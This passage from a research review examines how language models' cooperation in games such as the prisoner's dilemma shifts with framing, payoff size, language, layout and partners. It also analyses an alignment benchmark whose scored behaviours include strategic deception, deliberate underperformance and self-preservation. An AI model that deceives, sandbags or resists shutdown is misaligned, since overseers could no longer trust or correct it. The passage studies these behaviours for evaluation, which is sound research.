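Still, a classifier given only the topic, the world, the partner and the order of the options predicted 70% to 74% of the models' decisions correctly. When Robinson and Burden gave a classifier a numerical summary of the whole text instead, its accuracy for Llama rose from 74% to 82%. This is consistent with the models responding to circumstances in a stable way. But swapping the labels A and B changed 15% to 21% of decisions, so part of the pattern had nothing to do with cooperation.

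Some of the vignettes probably no longer describe a prisoner's dilemma. Robinson and Burden told Llama to leave the payoffs out of the vignettes so that the tested models would respond to the situation rather than recite a textbook answer. In their published example, the heads of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund choose between strict and flexible loan conditions. If both choose strict conditions, they have moderate success. If only one does, the other gains "a short-term reputation boost".

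In a prisoner's dilemma, that boost must be worth more than the moderate success, but the text does not say so. A reader who values lasting success more would be playing something closer to a stag hunt, where a player who expects cooperation does best by cooperating. A topic could then raise every model's cooperation rate because its vignettes describe games in which it is easier to cooperate. Robinson and Burden reply that the models often recognised the structure, and that their choices varied just as much in vignettes the models explicitly called a prisoner's dilemma. But a model could recognise a familiar type of story without ranking the outcomes as the payoff table does.

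### The same payoffs in larger numbers

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number avoids this problem. If a player cares only about the payoffs, the better action stays the same, so the change should have no effect. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this method to test five models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

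Their prompt tells a story about a criminal interrogation and asks the model to keep its total penalty low. In the basic version, each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives no penalty and the other player receives 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these numbers by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompt in five languages. Each model played against a copy of itself, which produced 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The cooperation rates for four of the factors were:

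| Factor | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 58% | 66% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 77% | 73% | 68% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 42% | 40% | 41% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 81% | 65% | 87% |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models when the numbers in the dilemma were smallest and the most cooperative when they were largest. Averaging the models hides much of this variation. Across all ten factors, a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates were 25 points apart on average, but the five-model average moved by only 15 points.

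Han and colleagues divided the variation among all combinations of model, language and factor as follows:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Average differences between models | 45.4% |
| Payoff size, common shift | 5.8% |
| Payoff size, different for each model | 17.9% |
| Language, common shift | 1.5% |
| Language, different for each model | 17.0% |
| Everything else | 12.3% |

The common effect of payoff size comes mostly from Grok. Without Grok, it falls to 0.9% of the variation and is no longer statistically significant. So changing the payoff size mainly affected models differently, whereas changing the topic in the vignettes mainly shifted them in the same direction.

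The theory assumes that the player cares only about the penalties. A player who also put a fixed value on loyalty would tend to defect more as the penalties grew, because betrayal would save more. Qwen's slight decline in cooperation fits this, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok moved strongly the other way. Han and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including that models rarely see payoffs below 1 and process decimals differently. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

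Changing the size of the numbers in a dilemma does not always change how models respond. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten other models divide pots of money of different sizes in the dictator game. The size of the pot did not meaningfully change the share they gave away.

Han and colleagues' data also contain evidence of stable differences between models. Gemini cooperated more than Claude in all 50 combinations of language and payoff size, although the gap was sometimes as small as a point. Gemini may be more cooperative in general, or the two models may just react differently to the interrogation story, since every test used that story and the same game.

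### Languages and personas

To compare languages, Han and colleagues kept existing translations in which the Chinese and Arabic prompts describe the payoffs as penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. A difference between the English and Chinese results may therefore come from this contradiction.

The English and Vietnamese prompts do not have this flaw, but cooperation rates still changed in different directions across models. Averaged over all payoff sizes, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 80% of rounds in English and 57% in Vietnamese, while Grok went from about 74% to 84%. GPT was the most cooperative model in English but the third most cooperative in Vietnamese. The difference might come from the language or from details of the translation, but either way, an English score is an unreliable guide for choosing a model for Vietnamese users.

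Each prompt also told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish. Qwen cooperated in 7% of rounds when told it was cooperative and in 80% when told it was selfish. Grok also cooperated more when told it was selfish, at every payoff size. All five models showed the same pattern when no number in the prompt exceeded 1.

Han and colleagues think the story may explain Qwen's and Grok's results, because a suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police. If Qwen took "cooperative" to mean helping the police, it followed the instruction, but the benchmark scored this as defection. The loading would then be negative, as it was for models P and Q in context C. Testing with opposite personas takes little work and could show designers that a story has reversed the meaning of their scale.

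### Layout, moral language and goals

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, changed only the layout of a persona, presenting it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. Four models played ten-round games against copies of themselves, with 30 games in each condition.

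GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the dilemma was written as a paragraph, but in only 23.0% when it was written as a bulleted list. The slight differences in wording between the two versions can't explain the drop, because GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 97% of rounds when given a table that repeats the list's phrases almost exactly. The largest difference between any two layouts was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2.

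Playing against a copy magnified some of these effects. If one copy defects slightly more, the other may retaliate, and cooperation can collapse. The change from paragraph to list altered GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 points against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, compared with 75 against a copy. Scores from a benchmark based on self-play can therefore greatly exaggerate a modest difference in behaviour.

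Ye and colleagues also described the actions in moral terms, as cooperating "fairly" or "exploiting" the other person. The payoffs stayed the same.

| | Change with moral wording, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek were statistically significant, so there is no sign that moral language makes models in general more cooperative. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate rose by 19.3 points, so it must have started at 80.7% or lower, yet in the layout experiment GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the same paragraph persona. Some other detail of the set-up presumably differed.

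Adding a single sentence about goals to the prompt can also separate models that otherwise behave alike. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model what it would do in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and after each possible outcome of the previous round. They asked every question 50 times. In the plain version, four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 out of 50 times.

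Pal and colleagues then added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost all the time. Llama 3.3 kept cooperating until its partner defected, and GPT-5 still cooperated in some situations after a defection. The original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points, so the new sentence mainly added emphasis. CoopEval gives its players a similar instruction, which may be one reason recent models defect so uniformly in its one-shot games.

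Differences were smaller under stronger instructions. When the prompt told the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five defected constantly, although GPT-5 and Llama did so less consistently in the first round. The instruction "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally. When an instruction is this strong, the score mostly measures whether the model obeys it.

### When a change should alter the choice

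Besides reacting to irrelevant details, models can ignore information that should affect their choices. Pal and colleagues told the models that the game had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. When a game is likely to end sooner, a player has less to gain from keeping a partner's goodwill.

Their game uses the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. The same calculation as for repetition in CoopEval shows how the chance of the game ending after each round affects play against a partner who never forgives a defection. If that chance is 1%, constant cooperation earns 300 points on average, while defecting from the start earns 104. If it is 50%, both strategies average 6 points.

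Claude and Llama played the same way at all four probabilities. Gemini became less likely to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 became less likely to cooperate after it had exploited its partner or after both had defected. Adding the new sentence did change Llama's play, though. In the original version, it sometimes cooperated after its partner had defected, but it never did once the prompt mentioned any chance of the game ending.

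Pal and colleagues also compared a game of "at least" ten rounds with one of exactly ten. GPT-5 defected only in the last round of the second game, where defection dominates, and the other four models cooperated to the end. GPT-5's cooperation rate in that game was therefore 90%, and the others' was 100%. The gap could mean that GPT-5 is less generous or that it alone thought about the last round, and the score is not enough to tell which.

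A benchmark that rewarded models for never changing their behaviour would rate the four models above GPT-5 on this test. Stability is therefore good only when the change in wording gives no reason to act differently.

### What a framing says about the partner

In a well-known precedent for these results, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play the same prisoner's dilemma as either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game", and people cooperated more under the community name. Lorè and Heydari cite this experiment as a reason to test whether language models respond to framing, as do Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues.

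One can argue that these people behaved quite sensibly, because the name told them something about what other players would do. Suppose someone dislikes exploiting a cooperative partner so much that it feels like losing 3 points. With the payoffs that Pal and colleagues used, this person's preferences are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

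Suppose a person should cooperate if their partner is more than 50% likely to do so. If the label "Community" raises the person's estimate of that likelihood from 40% to 60%, they switch from defection to cooperation, but their underlying tendency to cooperate (θ in psychometric terms) stays the same. The framing changes their belief about the partner, through which θ affects behaviour.

Robinson and Burden cite two later experiments with people that fit this account. Columbus, Münich and Gerpott (2020) found that players' perception of the situation mediated the framing effect. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020) found framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game, where the recipient makes no choice for the dictator to predict.

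The argument explains some of the results for language models. An ally is more likely to cooperate than an enemy, and all three of Robinson and Burden's models cooperated more with allies than with enemies. It also partly explains GPT-4's behaviour among friends. Lorè and Heydari report that GPT-4 justified cooperating with friends by citing the value of a long-term relationship. Friends usually meet again, so it was natural to infer that these players would too, but the description of the game contradicted this.

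It is much less convincing for changes that reveal nothing about the partner. A bulleted list or a smaller unit of payoff gives no hint of what a copy of the same model will do. Models also responded to wording in the dictator game that Cook and colleagues used. Some prompts addressed the model as "you", and others described the game in the third person and then asked it to play as "Player A". The estimated share of the pot that it gave away was:

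| | Addressed as "you" | Playing "Player A" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 54% |

Scout was clearly more generous than Mistral in one version and slightly less generous in the other, although the role and the money at stake were the same. However, some models may have misunderstood the game. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by saying that people commonly accept such offers. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, but here the dictator kept the whole pot if the recipient refused.

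Researchers could test the argument by asking each model, in every framing, how likely its partner is to cooperate. If a model's choices followed its estimates in the same way in all framings, that would be evidence that it responds consistently to its expectations. If its choices changed while its estimates stayed the same, the framing must have affected its choices in some other way.

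## Whether cooperation in one game goes with cooperation in others

Framing experiments change how a game is described but keep its rules the same. If cooperation is a general trait, it should also carry over to different games, so models that contribute the most to a common pot should also tend to return money in a trust game. Researchers have looked for this pattern in samples of hundreds or thousands of people, and their work shows what evidence would be needed to establish such a trait in models.

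### The cooperative phenotype

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) had 576 people make four decisions: how much to give in a dictator game, how much to send and to return in a trust game, and how much to contribute to a public good (described in McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018, *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*). The same people also played games in which they could pay to punish another player. The researchers then used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a few latent variables that could explain the correlations between many scores.

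The four cooperation decisions loaded on one factor and the punishment decisions on another. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand called the disposition behind the cooperation factor the "cooperative phenotype", a stable inclination to benefit others at one's own expense, which is cooperation in the sense of sacrifice. People who cooperate are apparently not especially likely to punish, even though theorists often regard paying to punish a free-rider as prosocial too.

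Other researchers have found much the same grouping with different games. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, Rostovtseva, Puurtinen and colleagues (2023) had 176 people play ten games on site, presented as everyday stories, for stakes more than 20 times as high. Generosity, trust, trustworthiness, sharing work, coordination and cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma grouped together, while punishment formed a separate component. Willingness to take the risky option in a stag hunt belonged to neither, which fits the earlier point that choices in a stag hunt depend mostly on what a player expects the partner to do. In *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, the cooperation factor also includes charitable donations and restraint in using a common resource.

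The strength of the factor is less consistent. According to Rostovtseva and colleagues, the two factors in the 2014 study explained 79% of the variation in people's decisions. Their own two components explained 41%, although they used a different statistical method. In *Empathy and mentalization as mediators between childhood maltreatment and social decision-making*, the figure was 35%, of which cooperation accounted for 19%. Rostovtseva and colleagues also warn that adding one decision, the offer in an ultimatum game, changed their second component considerably.

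*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) found weaker links in data on more than 7,000 people in four countries. In Norway, giving in a dictator game correlated at 0.22 with contributions to a public good but at only 0.05 with cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The Norwegians played the prisoner's dilemma about four months after the other two games, which may have lowered that correlation. Dictator giving and public good contributions correlated at 0.31 in an American sample, 0.13 in Austria and 0.12 in Sweden.

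Reigstad and colleagues also report that cooperation is stable over time. Norwegians who gave nothing in either of the first two games later cooperated at a rate of about 30%, compared with about 50% for those who had given part of their money. They also score each person's stability as 1 minus the difference between average cooperation at the two times, and 70.8% of people scored above 0.67. This evidence is weaker, because 55% would score above 0.67 if everyone picked two numbers between 0 and 1 at random.

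### The bifactor model

A one-factor model treats each decision as the result of a general factor and chance. This is too simple for games, because people may also have habits that apply to one game only. Someone who expects strangers to be honest will send more in the trust game, but that expectation is irrelevant to a dictator. The bifactor model adds a second latent variable for each game:

x = τ + λ_G G + λ_S S + ε

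The general factor, G, affects every decision. A specific factor, S, affects every round of one game and no other games. The model assumes G and S are uncorrelated.

Suppose all scores have a variance of 1, two rounds of the dictator game correlate at 0.80, and a dictator round correlates at 0.36 with a trust round. If the general factor affects both games equally, it accounts for 36% of the variation in a dictator decision. The specific factor accounts for 80 − 36 = 44%, and chance accounts for the other 20%. A researcher who averaged many rounds of the dictator game would get a very reliable score, but more than half of the variation in that score would be specific to that game.

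This makes the model well suited to cooperation benchmarks. If G accounts for most of the reliable variation, a single score per respondent is a fair summary, but if the specific factors do, each benchmark mainly measures its own game.

Haesevoets, Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) found an average correlation of 0.22 between seven games. They squared it and concluded that behaviour in one game explains less than 5% of behaviour in another. McAuliffe and colleagues object that the games do not cause one another. If two games depend equally on a common trait, the correlation between them equals the share of variation in each game that the trait explains, which here is 22%.

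The arithmetic in that reply is correct, but the reply assumes the common cause is a trait of interest. Economic games also share windfall money, anonymous partners and an experimenter in the background. A habit triggered by these features would raise all the correlations and appear in G. A good statistical fit cannot show that G is cooperativeness, so researchers also have to check whether G predicts anything outside the games.

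To fit a model with a general factor and specific factors, researchers need at least three scores for each specific factor. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand had only one round of each game, so they could not separate the general factor from the specific ones.

### A general factor that lost most of its predictive power

McAuliffe and colleagues recruited 276 people, mostly students, who decided how much to give in a dictator game and how much to send and return in a trust game. They made each of these three decisions six times, for real money, and got no feedback on dictator rounds. They also filled in questionnaires about their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and each nominated five people who knew them well. Of these friends and relatives, 587 rated the participants on the same traits.

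A one-factor model fitted the decisions badly. A model with one factor per game fitted well, and the three factors correlated at 0.53 to 0.63. McAuliffe and colleagues then used a variant called the S−1 bifactor model, in which one game has no specific factor and so defines the general factor. They chose the money returned in the trust game, because reciprocity, fairness and equality all give people a reason to return it. The model fits equally well whichever game is chosen, so they could not use the data to make this choice.

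Two hundred people came back at least a week later and played again. The general factor from each session had these correlations with the questionnaires:

| | First session: self-report | First session: peers | Second session: self-report | Second session: peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

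In the first session, every correlation except the one of 0.14 was statistically significant. The peer ratings are the most persuasive because participants who wanted to look generous in the laboratory could not directly influence them. By contrast, dictator giving on its own was almost unrelated to self-reported or peer-reported altruism (0.04 and 0.03). But some of the general factor's advantage may come from how the researchers specified the model. When analysed as a separate factor, the returns that define the general factor correlated with the same six ratings at only 0.02 to 0.22.

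In the second session, only the correlation with peer-rated trustworthiness remained significant, and it fell to 0.08 when McAuliffe and colleagues added the specific factors to the prediction. The smaller sample explains some of the change, but not the loss of the correlation with self-reported trust, which was significantly weaker than in the first session.

People's decisions in the two sessions correlated at 0.60 to 0.71, so they were not playing at random. Those who gave most in the first session still tended to give most in the second. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that people at first followed habits from everyday life, where selfishness can lose them friends, and then learned that nobody in these games would hold it against them. People gave and returned less in the second session, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

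A cooperation score may stay stable over time even if what it measures changes. This is a concern for language models, which have no equivalent of a person's first session, played without experience of the game. Their training text almost certainly includes many descriptions of these games, so their choices may reflect what they have learned about the prisoner's dilemma more than how they treat others.

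Evidence is mixed on whether cooperation in games goes with cooperation outside the laboratory. McAuliffe and colleagues cite several studies that found weak relationships between games and other measures of cooperation. Voors and colleagues (2012) wondered whether "a general cross-situational preference for pro-social behavior does not exist". In the 2014 study, average cooperation in the games correlated with people's stated values but not with their reports of past cooperative acts. Benz and Meier (2008) and Stoop (2014), among others, did find links between games and real-world helping.

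McAuliffe and colleagues think many of the disappointing studies relied on a single game to predict too much. One decision about 50 cents is a narrow sample of behaviour, so it should predict other narrow decisions in similar situations better than it predicts someone's general conduct. On this view, a benchmark needs many dissimilar situations before its average score can support a broad claim.

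### Twenty-five models and 38 games

Affonso's benchmark has the variety of games needed for this argument. Its 38 games fall into eight categories, including cooperation, trust, fairness, negotiation, coordination and competition. Affonso's main conclusion is that models are similar in strategic skill but differ greatly in cooperation. Coordination rates ranged only from 62% to 85%, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

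Affonso reports that trust shows "a parallel pattern". The trust index, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model, and 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most cooperative. These two results fit a general trait, but the developers' averages do not clearly support one. Average cooperation and average trust correlate at only about 0.1 across the seven developers. The correlation is low mainly because of Meta's only model, Llama 3.3, which cooperated in 19.9% of rounds but had a trust index of 0.59, above every other developer's average. Without Llama, the correlation rises to about 0.8. Because one model changes the result this much, we cannot tell from the averages whether cooperation and trust go together, and Affonso gives no correlation across the individual models.

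The evidence that cooperation is unrelated to bargaining is also weak. It comes from matches between models, in which demands stayed between 32% and 51% of the total regardless of a model's cooperation rate. But the highest cooperation rate in those matches was 56.8%, so they included no model with a rate near 70%. Elsewhere, Affonso reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% and offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, while OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more. This suggests that cooperation and modest demands may go together.

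Comparing games is also difficult because a model may not account for how two games differ. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, asked ten models to divide sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, with 150 requests in each condition. A player who fears rejection should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse, as in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot. Only five models generally offered more in the ultimatum game. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, offered more in the dictator game.

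Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five failed to distinguish the games. Such confusion could raise the correlation between two games, because a model that treats them as the same will behave similarly in both, which looks like a general trait. It could also lower the correlation, because a model that misreads only one of them will look inconsistent even if its preferences are stable.

Affonso's factor analysis does not show whether cooperation in one game goes with cooperation in others. It is a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture as much variation as possible. The first component explained 24.8% of the variation and the second 10.1%, and Affonso links them to prosociality and strategic competence. However, the scores measured things such as how random a model's choices were, how much they shifted in the last round and how often the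 model picked its favourite option, and Affonso describes the first component as "overall behavioural intensity".

It is not entirely clear what the games in the cooperation category have in common. In the harsh version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 points and the partner gets none. Two players who cooperate get 6 between them, so players who took turns exploiting each other would do better than players who always cooperated. The category also includes the El Farol bar game, where it is not obvious which choice is cooperative, because each player wants to go out only if fewer than 60% of the others do.

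### Types of players and generations of models

Affonso also sorts models by how they behave near the end of ten-round games, where both players know which round is the last. Some of the published cooperation rates are:

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
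| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso calls models like Opus terminal cooperators, models like Gemini 3 Pro strategic exploiters, and models like GPT-5 Nano unconditional defectors. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating in the last round, as Gemini did, but it is not classed as an exploiter because its cooperation rate in round nine was below 50%.

The paper suggests that Opus values cooperation for its own sake, but a simpler explanation is that Opus kept copying its partner. If partners cooperated in 59% of ninth rounds, Opus's usual responses to cooperation and defection would produce its 56.9% cooperation rate in round ten, even if it didn't treat the last round differently. Affonso accepts that these models may not reason backwards from the last round.

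A second classification uses each model's responses to its partner's last move, which may be more stable than its overall rate. Strict reciprocators such as Opus mostly cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection. Grudge-holders such as Gemini 3 Flash also return cooperation but almost never cooperate after a defection. Llama 3.3 cooperated less often after cooperation (14.3% of rounds) than after defection (22.2%). These labels are approximate too. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 72.2% of rounds after cooperation and 1.5% after defection, which makes it a grudge-holder by Affonso's thresholds, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

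Cooperation rates changed a lot between generations of models. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Neither trend reliably predicts how a developer's next model will behave. GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of rounds, about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in 35.7%, compared with 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

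Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but the published rates do not support this figure. GPT-5 Mini cooperated an eighth as often as GPT-4o Mini, and defection rose from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double. The factor of 33 comes from comparing the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since Affonso's paper appeared in April 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which Wu and colleagues tested for teamwork. Cooperation shifted so much between earlier generations that Affonso's rates are not a basis for predicting how often the newer models cooperate.

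### How far different partners could produce the gap

Affonso names the developer as the dominant predictor of cooperation. In the published rates, differences between developers account for about 40% of the variation among the 25 models, but randomly dividing the models into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average.

The type of test a model took accounts for almost as much of the variation, about 36%, whereas an arbitrary division of the models would account for about 4%. The average cooperation rate was 55% for the nine expensive models, which played only against fixed programs, and 30% for the sixteen that also played one another. But the expensive models are also generally larger and more capable, so we can't tell from these averages whether the model or the test produced the difference.

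Anthropic's models show the problem most clearly. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the sixteen, cooperated in 39.8% of rounds, compared with 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. Their partners were very different, however:

| | Partner had just cooperated | Cooperation after partner cooperated | Cooperation after partner defected |
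|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% of rounds | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% of rounds | 68.5% | 5.1% |

One can use these figures to estimate how often each model would cooperate in rounds two to ten with the other's partners. Opus cooperated in about 68% of those rounds and Haiku in about 37%, a gap of 31 points. Haiku's rate would rise to 51% with Opus's mix of cooperative and uncooperative partners, and Opus's would fall to 49% with Haiku's mix. The partners' behaviour accounts for 14 to 20 points of the gap, or roughly half, depending on which model one adjusts.

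A partner's behaviour depends partly on the model's own moves. When Haiku defects against tit-for-tat, the program defects in the next round, and Haiku's record then shows an uncooperative partner. Some of the difference in partners' behaviour would therefore have arisen even if both models had faced the same opponents, so it doesn't follow that the test design caused half the gap.

Playing against other models could still lower a frontier model's score a lot. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperates. If Opus responded to GPT-5 Nano as it did to the fixed programs, it would cooperate in the opening round and rarely afterwards, or about 15% of the time overall. The results also depend on which other models take part. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), which covers 529 pairings of models in four games, reports that similar models cooperate more with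 each other. A tournament with many models from one family could therefore raise that family's scores.

The mix of games may also have differed. Affonso lists 13 fixed opponents for the prisoner's dilemmas but only three general-purpose ones for games without their own set. So roughly three quarters of a frontier model's cooperation trials were probably prisoner's dilemmas, which make up only four of the ten games when models play one another.

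Different partners cannot explain all the differences in cooperation rates, because a model makes its opening move before its partner has done anything. In round one, Opus cooperated every time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 12.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.4%. The models themselves therefore differ greatly, at least in this set of games. The size of the gap between tiers is doubtful, as is any ranking of models whose overall rates are fairly close.

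### What the public data would allow

Affonso has published every decision, so other researchers could do much better than this estimate without a new experiment. They could compare all 25 models using only games against opponents that ignore what the model does, such as "always cooperate", "always defect" and the random player, so that every model faces the same behaviour. They could also compare opening moves, which don't depend on the partner, although several models always cooperate in round one and so can't be ranked against each other.

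The next step would be to calculate each model's rate in each game and correlate those rates between games across models. Researchers should repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time, since Llama alone can change the correlation between developers' averages from 0.8 to 0.1. Even then, 25 models would give only rough estimates, as the earlier confidence interval for a correlation showed.

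A bifactor model would give results too unstable to trust, because it would estimate 27 quantities from 25 AI models. With the prisoner's dilemmas as the reference, these quantities are ten general loadings, six specific loadings, ten residual variances and a correlation between the two specific factors. The data do meet the minimum of three scores per specific factor, with four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games and three trust games.

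Averaging the scores within each type of game would simplify the factor model, but three averages are too few to test whether a single factor fits. They have only three correlations, which three loadings can normally reproduce exactly whether or not a general trait exists. Adding dictator gifts and ultimatum offers would give ten correlations and five loadings. The one-factor model could then fail to fit, although with 25 AI models only a serious misfit would be detectable.

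All these analyses would also share the limits of the original tests. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories, goals and personas but did not do so at scale, so a general factor in these data could come from the shared prompt format.

### A general factor of alignment

Research on alignment, meaning roughly whether a model behaves honestly, safely and under human control, has found a much stronger general factor. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as resisting flattery, protecting private data and refusing to help with sabotage. Many scenarios apply pressure over several turns. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan that loses $90 per customer, and cites past successes whenever the model objects. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each response from 1 to 5.

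The 37 behaviours had an average correlation of 0.54 with one another. The leading component in a principal component analysis explained 60.2% of the variation between models, and the next explained 7.8%. To check whether chance could produce this, Petrova and Burden ran a parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random data of the same size. The leading component captured as much variation as 22.3 average behaviours in the real data, but less than 5.3 in 95% of the random datasets.

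Thirty-six of the behaviours loaded positively on the general factor, from 0.23 for not underperforming on purpose to 0.96 for avoiding strategic deception. The exception was self-preservation, at −0.11, which is too weak to interpret. With 24 models, a correlation of that size has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.49 to 0.30. Petrova and Burden take the negative loading to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preserving behaviour. But they give high scores to models that support human control, for instance by wanting to keep a switch that can shut them down, so a negative loading would mean that otherwise well-aligned models did slightly worse in these scenarios.

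The sample is the main weakness, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge. They had fewer models than behaviours, and the models came from only nine developers. The parallel analysis makes it unlikely that the general factor is due to chance alone, but it treats the models as independent. If some developers do more safety training of every kind, all 37 scores will rise together even if the behaviours share no mechanism inside the model. This may not matter to someone choosing a model, but it matters a great deal to someone who hopes that training honesty will also improve safety.

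General capability could also raise all the scores. Among the 19 models with a capability index, the general factor correlated with that index at 0.72, so the two share about half their variation. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, removing the effect of capability would lower the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to roughly 0.33. A general factor would remain, but it would be much less dominant.

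Relying on one main judge is a further risk. If a model's tone leads Claude Opus 4.5 to score it slightly higher in every scenario, the effect could look like a general factor. Petrova and Burden checked for this more carefully than most. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score on 50 transcripts, and at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's scores and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's on about 450. The judge also showed almost no extra preference for Anthropic's models.

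These checks support the individual scores, but they do not show how much of the correlation between behaviours comes from the judge. Humans and the judge often disagreed about which faults a response contained even when their overall scores matched, as one would expect if both were partly scoring a general impression. To separate the judge's effect from correlation between the behaviours themselves, several judges would have to score every scenario, so that researchers could add a specific factor for each judge, as McAuliffe and colleagues did for each game.

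Even a sound general factor of alignment would not establish a general factor of cooperation. The battery contains no set of social dilemmas, and the closest of its 37 behaviours to cooperation is acting appropriately alongside other AI agents. This behaviour loads at 0.86 on the general factor, so models that do well on the other behaviours tend to do well on it too. But acting appropriately in a group can mean refusing to go along with the group, as in the teamwork benchmark.

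Seven models appear in both Petrova and Burden's study and Affonso's, which allows a rough comparison:

| | Alignment score (1 to 5) | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.66 | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.65 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.28 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.00 | 56.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.70 | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.32 | 19.9% |

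The two scores correlate at 0.53, but with seven models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. GPT-5 Mini ranked fifth of 24 for alignment but was the second least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. A model can evidently resist manipulation and protect users' data while defecting in nearly every round of a game that rewards defection.

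## What personality questionnaires measure in language models

Researchers have tested measurement invariance between people and language models mostly with personality questionnaires, not games. Most of these questionnaires cover the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness is the usual self-report counterpart of cooperativeness. In the IPIP-NEO-300, a free 300-item questionnaire, one of the six facets of agreeableness is called "cooperation".

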